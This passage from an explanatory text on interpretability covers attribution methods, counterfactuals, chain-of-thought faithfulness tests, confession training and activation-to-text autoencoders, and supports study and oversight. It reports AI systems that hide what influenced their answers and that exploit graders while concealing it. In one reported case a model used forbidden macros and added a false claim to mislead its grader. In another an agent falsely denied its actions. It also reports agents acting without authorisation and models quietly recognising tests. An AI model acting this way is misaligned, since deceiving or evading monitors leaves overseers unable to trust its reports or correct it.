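A surrogate can also be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses such trees to reason about models that cannot be read directly, provided the tree imitates the model closely enough. In this example, a small tree can match every decision, and the applicant's path through it would be "late payment and flagged postcode, therefore refuse".

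#### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that gives a different result. Sandra Wachter and colleagues introduced the usual formula in 2017, and State and colleagues set it out as a search for the altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the searcher wants, d measures how far x′ is from the real case x, and λ sets the penalty for missing the target. With a target of 30 and a distance that counts changed flags, the answer is to remove the postcode flag. This one change brings the risk to exactly 30, and the lender approves the loan. Removing the late payment would also reverse the refusal, but it reduces the risk to 10, which misses the target, so the formula ranks it lower.

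Users can restrict the search, for example to changes that a loan applicant could make. This is sensible when the aim is to advise applicants, but it is bad practice for engineers who are checking the system. The restricted search leaves out age and ethnic origin because applicants cannot change them, so it will never show that one of them decided the case.

#### Which fault the engineer would suspect

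| Result in front of the engineer | Likely suspicion |
|---|---|
| Shapley values: late payment 25, postcode 5 | The late payment is a mistake in her file, or the formula punishes late payments too heavily |
| Counterfactual: approved without the postcode flag | The lender is refusing people because of where they live |
| Risk for all four combinations of late payment and postcode: 10, 30, 10 and 40 | The postcode makes a late payment count for half as much again |

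An engineer who saw only the Shapley values might check the payment record, find it correct and close the case, since a late payment is a legitimate reason for a refusal. The counterfactual identifies the postcode as a factor. But if the engineer then tested the postcode only on applicants who had always paid on time, it would have no effect, and the suspicion would seem unfounded. The four runs in the last row show that the postcode changes the decision for an applicant with a late payment but not for one who has always paid on time.

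All of these results are correct. But Shapley's method splits the 10 points in the last term of the formula equally between the two flags, which hides that the points arise only when both flags are present.

### The choice of baseline

The Shapley values also depend on the comparison. If the baseline is someone other than an applicant with no flags, the same refusal gives different results:

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Late payment | Postcode |
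|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Late payment only | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Flagged postcode only | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Each row uses a different baseline and so explains something different. The second, for example, explains why the lender refused this applicant and not someone else who had paid late. A company that wanted to play down the postcode could choose the third row without publishing a false number. A lender should therefore state the baseline with every attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes the baseline among the choices that researchers should report.

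Choosing a baseline is harder for images, because there is no agreed neutral image. Researchers use black, blurred or average images. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit because it already matches the baseline, even if it is part of the dark patch on an X-ray that produced the diagnosis.

When inputs are related, the software also needs a rule for leaving one out. Sarpong and Commey describe two main options. The interventional option replaces the input without changing the others, which may create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The conditional option fills the gap with values that are plausible given the known inputs. Suppose the lender's file also contains the applicant's phone model, which the formula does not use, and people in flagged postcodes tend to own old phones. The conditional option would attribute part of the decision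 to the phone, because it helps to predict the postcode. This might be useful to an investigator looking for proxies, but removing the phone from the formula's inputs would not change any decisions.

### Too many combinations, and inputs without names

Three on-off inputs have eight combinations, but thirty have about 1.07 billion, and a computer that ran a thousand a second would need twelve days to try them all for one applicant. A shortcut can calculate exact Shapley values quickly for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software tries a sample of combinations and estimates the rest, which adds random error to the explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run as SHAP's. An operator who wants to reproduce an explanation also has to store the explanation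 software's random seed.

Many systems have inputs that mean nothing to a person on their own, such as the brightness of a single pixel. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that engineers can train software to translate raw inputs into terms such as "sepsis" or "street sign", but that this generally takes many examples that pair the raw data with the right term. Testing a counterfactual is harder still, because to show that a face recognition system ignores gender, a tester would need a second face that was the same in every respect except gender.

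Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that if a dispute depends on a factor the company never recorded, the two sides could agree on a stand-in for it. Courts can also draw conclusions against a party that should have had the information, which gives companies a reason to collect it.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured the effect of deleting a protected trait from a model. They trained models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. At the chosen cut-off, one model found 89 per cent of the men who had had a heart attack and 75 per cent of the women. When the researchers removed every term that involved sex, the gap shrank by only about two-thirds, so other survey answers must have carried some of the same information. Height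 may be one of them, since it was among the inputs and differs between men and women.

### How faithful the explanations are

Most tests of faithfulness lack a known right answer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had one, because one of their models was simple enough for them to read off the exact importance of every input across the population. They applied the standard explanation software to that model as a black box. With 500 samples, SHAP's general-purpose version put about 94 per cent of pairs of inputs in the right order of importance. LIME ordered about 81 per cent correctly regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of the ten inputs it ranked highest were in the true top ten. Ranking inputs across a population is easier than explaining one decision, because random errors partly cancel out.

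#### Scrambling the model

Many methods explain an image model's output with a map that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test of these methods in 2018. The tester replaces the model's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and makes the map again at each stage. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that if the map reflects what the model learned, it should become less and less like the original. If it hardly changes, the method is probably picking out edges and textures that are in the picture regardless of what the model does.

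Some popular methods failed this test in 2018, and newer studies still find problems. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a model that recognises plant diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. After the researchers scrambled the final layer and the block before it, maps from the SmoothGrad method still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, where 1 means an identical ranking of the pixels. The maps changed substantially only after the researchers scrambled earlier layers too. For another method, Grad-CAM, the correlation fell to 0.39 after the first step and later to below 0.2. An engineer using SmoothGrad on this model could see a diseased patch highlighted and conclude that the model had learned to recognise the disease, when much of the map came from the photograph alone.

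The result of this test can depend on how the tester measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map looked like a clear failure on one measure, scoring 0.963 out of 1 for similarity after the researchers had scrambled the whole model. But the most highlighted tenths of the original and new maps overlapped by only 11 per cent, barely more than the 10 per cent expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only alongside others because of such problems. A map can also pass the test and still highlight the wrong pixels, since passing shows only that the map changes with the model's parameters.

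A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest, retrain the model without them and measure how much accuracy it loses. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a 2019 benchmark did this for images and found that many popular methods picked inputs no better than random selection did.

#### Disagreement between methods and between models

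Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. The best-known study, by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, compared six methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the typical correlation between two methods' rankings in that study was below 0.5. *XALIGN* (2026) compared two versions of SHAP with LIME on data that included German credit records, and found that the methods sometimes disagreed even on whether a given value counted for or against a person.

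The loan example shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions. The disagreement is still a problem in practice if the engineer doesn't know which question each method answers. Agreement is only weak reassurance, since related methods can share a mistake.

Even a single method can give different results for two equally accurate models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance can be faithful to each model, stable from one retraining to the next, and complete, meaning that it puts every input above or below every other. For example, if a credit model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, a lender that retrains it on the same data with different random seeds may find that income is the most important factor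 about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

They propose training about 25 models and averaging the results, with ties for inputs that the data cannot separate. The average is a stable description of what the data support, but it may not describe the one model that refused the applicant. For an engineer looking for the cause of a particular refusal, the explanation should change when the model changes. The instability matters more when a lender draws a general conclusion, such as that its models do not rely on a proxy for race, because the next retraining could reverse that conclusion.

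#### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attributions can answer counterfactual questions at all. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the real case.

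A second lender uses the formula 10 + 25L + 10I + 5P, with the same cut-off. The refused applicant again has a risk of 40, and the Shapley values against a baseline of no flags are again 25 for late payment and 5 for the postcode. But without the postcode flag her risk would be 35, and this lender would still refuse her. The two lenders therefore produce identical attributions, although the postcode decided the case only at the first.

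Bilodeau and colleagues proved something much stronger for models that can take on a wide range of shapes, as neural networks can, and for inputs that vary continuously. Whatever two kinds of behaviour a user wants to distinguish near a given case, there are models that behave in these two ways and have the same attribution. Any rule for reading the attributions then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

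Sensitivity is the worst-case chance that the rule detects a dependence that exists, and specificity is the worst-case chance that it reports no dependence when there is none. If a rule detects any real dependence at least 80 per cent of the time, then for some models without the dependence it will wrongly report one at least 80 per cent of the time, so in the worst case it does no better than random guessing.

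A worst case may be rare in practice, so the group also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They tested whether the attributions could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images. The networks were small by today's standards, and the theorem does not apply to models that only add up straight-line effects or to a formula with three on-off inputs.

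*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs can fail on very simple functions if a group of inputs is correlated. It proposes giving credit to groups instead. In the loan example, the explanation would give 30 points to "late payment and flagged postcode" together, which is less precise but closer to what the formula does.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a specific question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and more than 90 per cent of real dependences found, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. A fast model can complete these runs in seconds. This suggests that engineers correcting a system can use attributions to decide what to test, and reruns to provide the evidence. Reruns also guard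 against deception, because people can manipulate a model or its explanations to hide a fault.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Some researchers think the search for better explanation software is a mistake. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should use models people can read directly for important decisions. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a similar position for data in tables, arguing that an explanation added afterwards may not match what the model does.

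A leading example is the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers developed. It calculates its output as

constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each function fᵢ depends on one input and can be plotted as a curve of any shape. For example, risk might fall with age up to 50 and then rise. Each fᵢⱼ depends on two inputs and can be plotted as a coloured grid. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the explanation of a single prediction is exact, because it consists of the numbers the model added up. Such a model could represent the lender's formula with a separate term for late payment combined with postcode, and the engineer would see the 10 points in that term without running anything.

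On the heart attack data, the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, was barely less accurate than the best model, though lower accuracy is the usual objection to readable models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten types of model by how often each gave a higher score to a random person who had had a heart attack than to a random person who had not. The explainable boosting machine did so 84.3 per cent of the time and the best model 84.4 per cent. Adding two inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, made far more difference, raising all ten models to about 89 per cent, but those inputs are often consequences of the heart attack that the model is supposed to detect.

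Broader comparisons are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets and rated them with the Elo system from chess. After tuning, the explainable boosting machine scored 1292, ahead of random forests (1201) and far ahead of linear models (919), but well behind the leader's 1569. That gap means the leader would beat the explainable boosting machine on about five datasets in six. On average, the best model for each dataset had an error 14 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 6 per cent lower than the overall leader's.

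The gap may be narrowing. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same additive kind that ranked in the top third of more than 30 models across 300 datasets. On 40 datasets where the new cases came from a region that the training data did not cover, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular but less readable model. This could matter to a lender that starts serving a new kind of customer, although the experiment tested only one kind of change.

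A lender can train both kinds of model on its own data and compare their accuracy. If the difference is as small as in the heart study, the lender has little reason to use a model whose explanations must be estimated. If the readable model makes noticeably more errors, the lender has to weigh those errors against the benefit of finding the model's faults sooner.

Readable models still have problems. With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs, and a model that used them all would be hard to understand, so the software selects only some. Caraker and colleagues found that the instability caused by correlated inputs was most extreme in lasso regression, a simple linear method that tends to keep one of two similar inputs and drop the other. A readable model can also be unlawful, like the table of points used to refuse the Finnish applicant a loan.

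Additive models also need inputs that are meaningful alone or in pairs, such as income and late payments. Pixels and words mostly are not, so for X-rays and written documents operators still depend on reruns and estimates, or on what a language model writes about its own reasons.

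## What language models say about their own decisions

A language model can give reasons for every answer in ordinary words, without separate explanation software. A lender that used one to assess loan applications could store the text. Producing explanations routinely would then cost almost nothing, although reading them would take time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how much twelve models wrote before they answered multiple-choice questions. The median ranged across models from 827 to 3,818 tokens, or very roughly 600 to 2,900 words. At the longer end, a person would need more than ten minutes to read the reasons for one decision, so another language model would probably do most of the reading.

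The bigger problem is that the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it made its decision. A developer can read the model's reasons in the text it writes while working out an answer, ask it for a report afterwards, or train a second model to translate its activations into words.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so a model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. This makes a chain of thought more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward. But the model also does a great deal of computation between one token and the next, none of which appears in the text.

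*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's text can misrepresent its computation, and no single test detects all three.

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer at once, then writes plausible steps towards it | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more, but the words don't reflect that computation | Cut or alter some steps, and see whether the answer gets worse |
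| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether accuracy falls |

#### Planting a hint

The hint test resembles the experiment with the nylon stockings, in which position influenced shoppers who never mentioned it. It has four steps:

1. The tester gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The tester asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B.
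3. If the model switches to B, the tester counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a judge (usually another language model) reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six types of hint. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so thorough-looking reasoning was not a sign of faithfulness. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates a little, then the improvement levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints for a higher score, their reasoning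 mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on twelve openly available models from nine families, with 498 questions and more explicit hints. The overall acknowledgement rate was much higher, at 69.7 per cent. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement.

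The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case, and also used a second procedure that searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
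| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag that looks like the official answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grading system expects this answer" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Someone got this from the answer key without authorisation" | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two counts differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any reasoning that mentioned the opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B, says it will work the problem out independently, and then reaches B by a weak argument. The model has mentioned the hint but denied its influence. An investigator reading this would still know what to test next, so the phrase search's broader count may be more useful for finding faults.

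The test also counts some hints that had no influence, because a model may change its answer for other reasons. Young ran each hint 5,976 times, and the hint about an earlier conversation was followed by a switch in 11 per cent of runs, or about 650. Suppose any extra sentence, even an irrelevant one, changed the answer in 9 per cent of runs, and a third of those changes were to the hinted option by chance. That would account for about 180 of the 650 switches. Excluding them would raise the rate for this hint from 35.5 to about 49 per cent.

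Using a keyword search, Young also found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Part of the gap may instead arise because the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves little room to discuss a hint.

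Whatever the cause, a lender that stored only the final answers would lose most of this evidence. A lender that buys access to somebody else's model may have no choice, as it may never see the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to keep that reasoning private, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

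#### When the reasoning leaves something out

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint in favour of B might lead a model to look for evidence supporting B, write it down and base its answer on it. The text would then correctly describe how the model got from the evidence to the answer, but not why it considered only that evidence. If B is wrong, someone trying to prevent the error would still need to know that the hint had influenced the search for evidence.

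*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a way to find where in a model's reasoning a hint takes effect. The hint might produce an argument so illogical that the model would normally reject it, or a slight bias that builds up sentence by sentence. The investigator stops the reasoning at different points, has the model continue from each point many times, and compares how often it reaches the hinted answer. If that share jumps from 30 to 70 per cent after a particular sentence, that sentence deserves a closer look. The method is similar to the reruns that test the effect of an applicant's postcode, except that the investigator varies the reasoning instead of the inputs.

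Omissions seem to be less common when a model must work something out to use a hint, such as decoding a hint written in code. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicated this effect on eleven models. The experiments covered only simple hints, and nobody told the models to conceal anything. The paper warns that the effect may not survive training against a monitor, a program that checks the model's behaviour for signs of trouble.

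This is more reassuring about complicated misconduct than about ordinary bias. An agent may need to write down its plan to carry out a long series of forbidden steps, but a model can mark down applicants from a certain postcode without having to work anything out. The postcode could therefore influence every refusal without appearing in the model's written reasoning.

The protection also weakens as models learn to do more without written reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of its chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning, and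 that it could control the content of its reasoning substantially better when instructed to. A model would probably need that control to mislead a monitor on purpose, though having it doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. Google DeepMind found no such increase in control in its Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning, but it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

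Developers can also make the text less faithful themselves, by penalising what a model writes instead of what it does.

### Reports written after the answer

A user can also ask a model why it gave an answer. To reply, the model processes the whole conversation again and writes a likely continuation. It may draw on the text of the conversation, which an outsider could read just as well, on its own activations, which someone reading only the text can't see, or on both. If it draws only on the text, its report is an educated guess, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people's reports were.

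A language model's account of its own decisions can be false even about what the model did. In October 2026, ABC News reported that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied what it had done.

#### Training models to confess

Models may give false reports partly because of how developers train them. If a grader rewards answers that look successful, a model that takes a shortcut and hides it can score better than one that admits it. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a way to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A grader scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score has no effect on the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a programming task could therefore keep its reward for the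 task and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. Because that figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, the share of breaches it left unconfessed is higher. If the model broke an instruction in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it failed to confess 22 per cent of its breaches.

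A confession would be useful for routine checking because it is short and shows where to look. However, a model can confess only to breaches it can recognise, so it won't report a breach caused by misunderstanding an instruction. A confession also identifies an error without explaining its cause. A lender might learn from a confession that the model ignored the rule about verifying income, but would still have to find out why.

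#### Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do

To test for self-knowledge, a researcher has to compare a model's account of itself with the best account an outsider could give. Felix Binder and colleagues did this in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on something other than the records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, such as predicting a property of a short answer, but the researchers could not reproduce it on more complex ones.

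In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues asked 21 open models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. This suggests that the models were describing language in general rather than themselves.

A study by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues comes closest to the decisions in this field. They trained models to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights, for example a strong preference for natural light over quiet surroundings. The models could not work out random weights from common sense, yet they reported them fairly accurately, even though they had been trained only on choices. Further training made the reports more accurate, including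 those about decisions for which the researchers had set no weights. The design resembles that of the experiment, which Morris also worked on, in which people stated how they weighed the features of rental homes.

Explanations can also be useful even if nobody can establish where they come from. Harry Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models and found that reading a model's explanation helped an observer predict its answers to related cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for it, even when the other model was more capable. However, a minority of the models' own explanations were seriously misleading. Davies and Bearman suggest using this kind of evaluation to compare models from different developers.

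Together, these studies make it likely that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, at least about simple features of their decisions. They do not give a lender a way to tell whether a particular report is correct, so the lender still has to rerun the case to check.

### Translating activations into text

The model computes its answer from its activations, so they cannot leave out what determined the answer, whereas a report can. But they are lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.), which introduced a method of turning activations into sentences.

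The method uses two further models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation at a single token and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers. A description counts as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. Training therefore reduces the loss

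L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it. The double bars with the square mean that the software takes the difference between each original number and its rebuilt counterpart, squares these differences and adds them up.

To put the loss on a scale, the researchers compare it with the error they would make by guessing the average activation, h̄, every time:

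share of variance recovered = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the share recovered is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start with examples from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the share recovered to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes new descriptions and learns to favour those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor practises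 on the same descriptions. This raises the share recovered to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The measure treats all variation in the numbers alike, so a description that scores 0.7 does not necessarily contain 70 per cent of the model's reasons, and it could omit the factor that decided the answer. The loss also does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code of meaningless phrases that the reconstructor learns to decode. To check for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must have been in the ordinary meaning of the words.

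#### A reward that the model never mentioned

In one experiment similar to the hint test, researchers could also examine the model's activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations.

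To see whether this information affected the answer, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change had less effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions had identified something that influenced the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

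#### English questions with Russian answers

The most complete example of an investigation aimed at repair began with an error in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the user had written only in English.

In one of these conversations, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", which suggested that the model had picked up on faint, misleading cues and was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and ran the conversation again, the model still answered in Russian. An engineer who had only the text might have blamed the word "vodka" and looked no further.

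They then searched the descriptions from five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively, for the names of languages. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently, long before the model had written a word in it, while other foreign languages hardly came up at all, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

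The researchers suspected that the model had learned to look so persistently for a user's "real" language from malformed training examples, in which someone had translated a non-English prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model could do well on these examples only by guessing the original language from traces left in the translation. The researchers later found training data that fit this description.

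The investigation led from individual errors to a fault in the data. The descriptions provided the crucial clue, but the researchers still had to work out what sort of data could produce such a habit. They could also search the training data, which a customer or regulator usually cannot. Finding data that fit a hypothesis does not prove that they caused the behaviour. Training the model again without those data would test this directly.

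#### When the descriptions contradict the output

Some behaviour that looks like deception could have several causes. In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the calculator and relied on that result. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network influence an output, also indicated that the earlier result had outweighed the calculator's.

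A case involving Claude Mythos Preview looks worse. The task forbade macros, which are stored sequences of commands. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was treating that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though it did not mention this in its written output.

The descriptions also suggest that models often recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, which matters when testing a system before and after a repair. The percentages are useful only for comparison. In one safety test, the descriptions revealed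 less awareness than the model's written reasoning, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

#### Searching for a hidden fault

To measure how much the method helps, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model with a known fault. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by the programs that grade AI models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that graders favour chocolate. These odd behaviours were errors caused by an underlying fault, the habit of exploiting graders' supposed biases.

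An AI agent then investigated the model, using different tools in different runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent identified the underlying fault. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when it had the descriptions but no access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for examining activations.

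This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed about six times in seven. The descriptions helped it connect a behaviour it had already noticed to the common cause, a step that attributions and counterfactuals leave to the investigator. They did not help it find significantly more of the odd behaviours. The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that linked them. Where the agent could search the documents that had introduced the fault, a simple search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

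#### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. When the model was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. When the text was about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text did not mention. The verbalizer invented such details at roughly the same rate throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

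Statements about the general theme of a text are right more often than names or quotations, and even the false details are usually related to the subject. A statement is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers deleted individual statements to see how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true statements made it worse than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too unreliable to determine whether a particular statement was true.

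Readers can check the verbalizer's claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model was computing, which are the ones an investigator wants. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may add its own inferences to what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still see an advantage over asking the model directly, because a question such as "Did you think the user was Russian?" suggests an answer, while the verbalizer receives only one activation and no question. They advise using the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them, as they did when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

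The method also requires a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. For the wordiest model in Young's test, describing every token of a typical piece of reasoning would take about 1.9 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. An operator could use the method on selected parts of suspicious cases, or on a small sample of all cases, but not on every decision in full.

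### How far developers rely on these methods

Developers already use written reasoning to monitor their models. Davies and Bearman report that after a hacking incident in which OpenAI agents acted without authorisation, OpenAI said its monitor of written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman also compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about written reasoning, and found that none of them reports a full set of tests for the different ways it can be unfaithful. The published results come mostly from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and each company measures faithfulness differently. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning so that they can verify the figures.

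Anthropic's interpretability team expects to depend less on what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and says written reasoning will probably decline, which is one reason to inspect activations directly. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitoring models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

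## Whether people can find a fault from an explanation

Even a faithful explanation helps to correct a system only if a reader notices that something is wrong. The kind of error to look for depends on the reader's job. An engineer looking for a fault wants to know whether the system relies on something it should ignore. She can compare hundreds of explanations, rerun cases and spend a week on the question. A doctor reading a computer's diagnosis has to decide whether that one diagnosis is wrong, usually within minutes and with no access to the model. An explanation that helps the engineer may therefore be of little use to the doctor.

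### Discoveries that persuaded engineers

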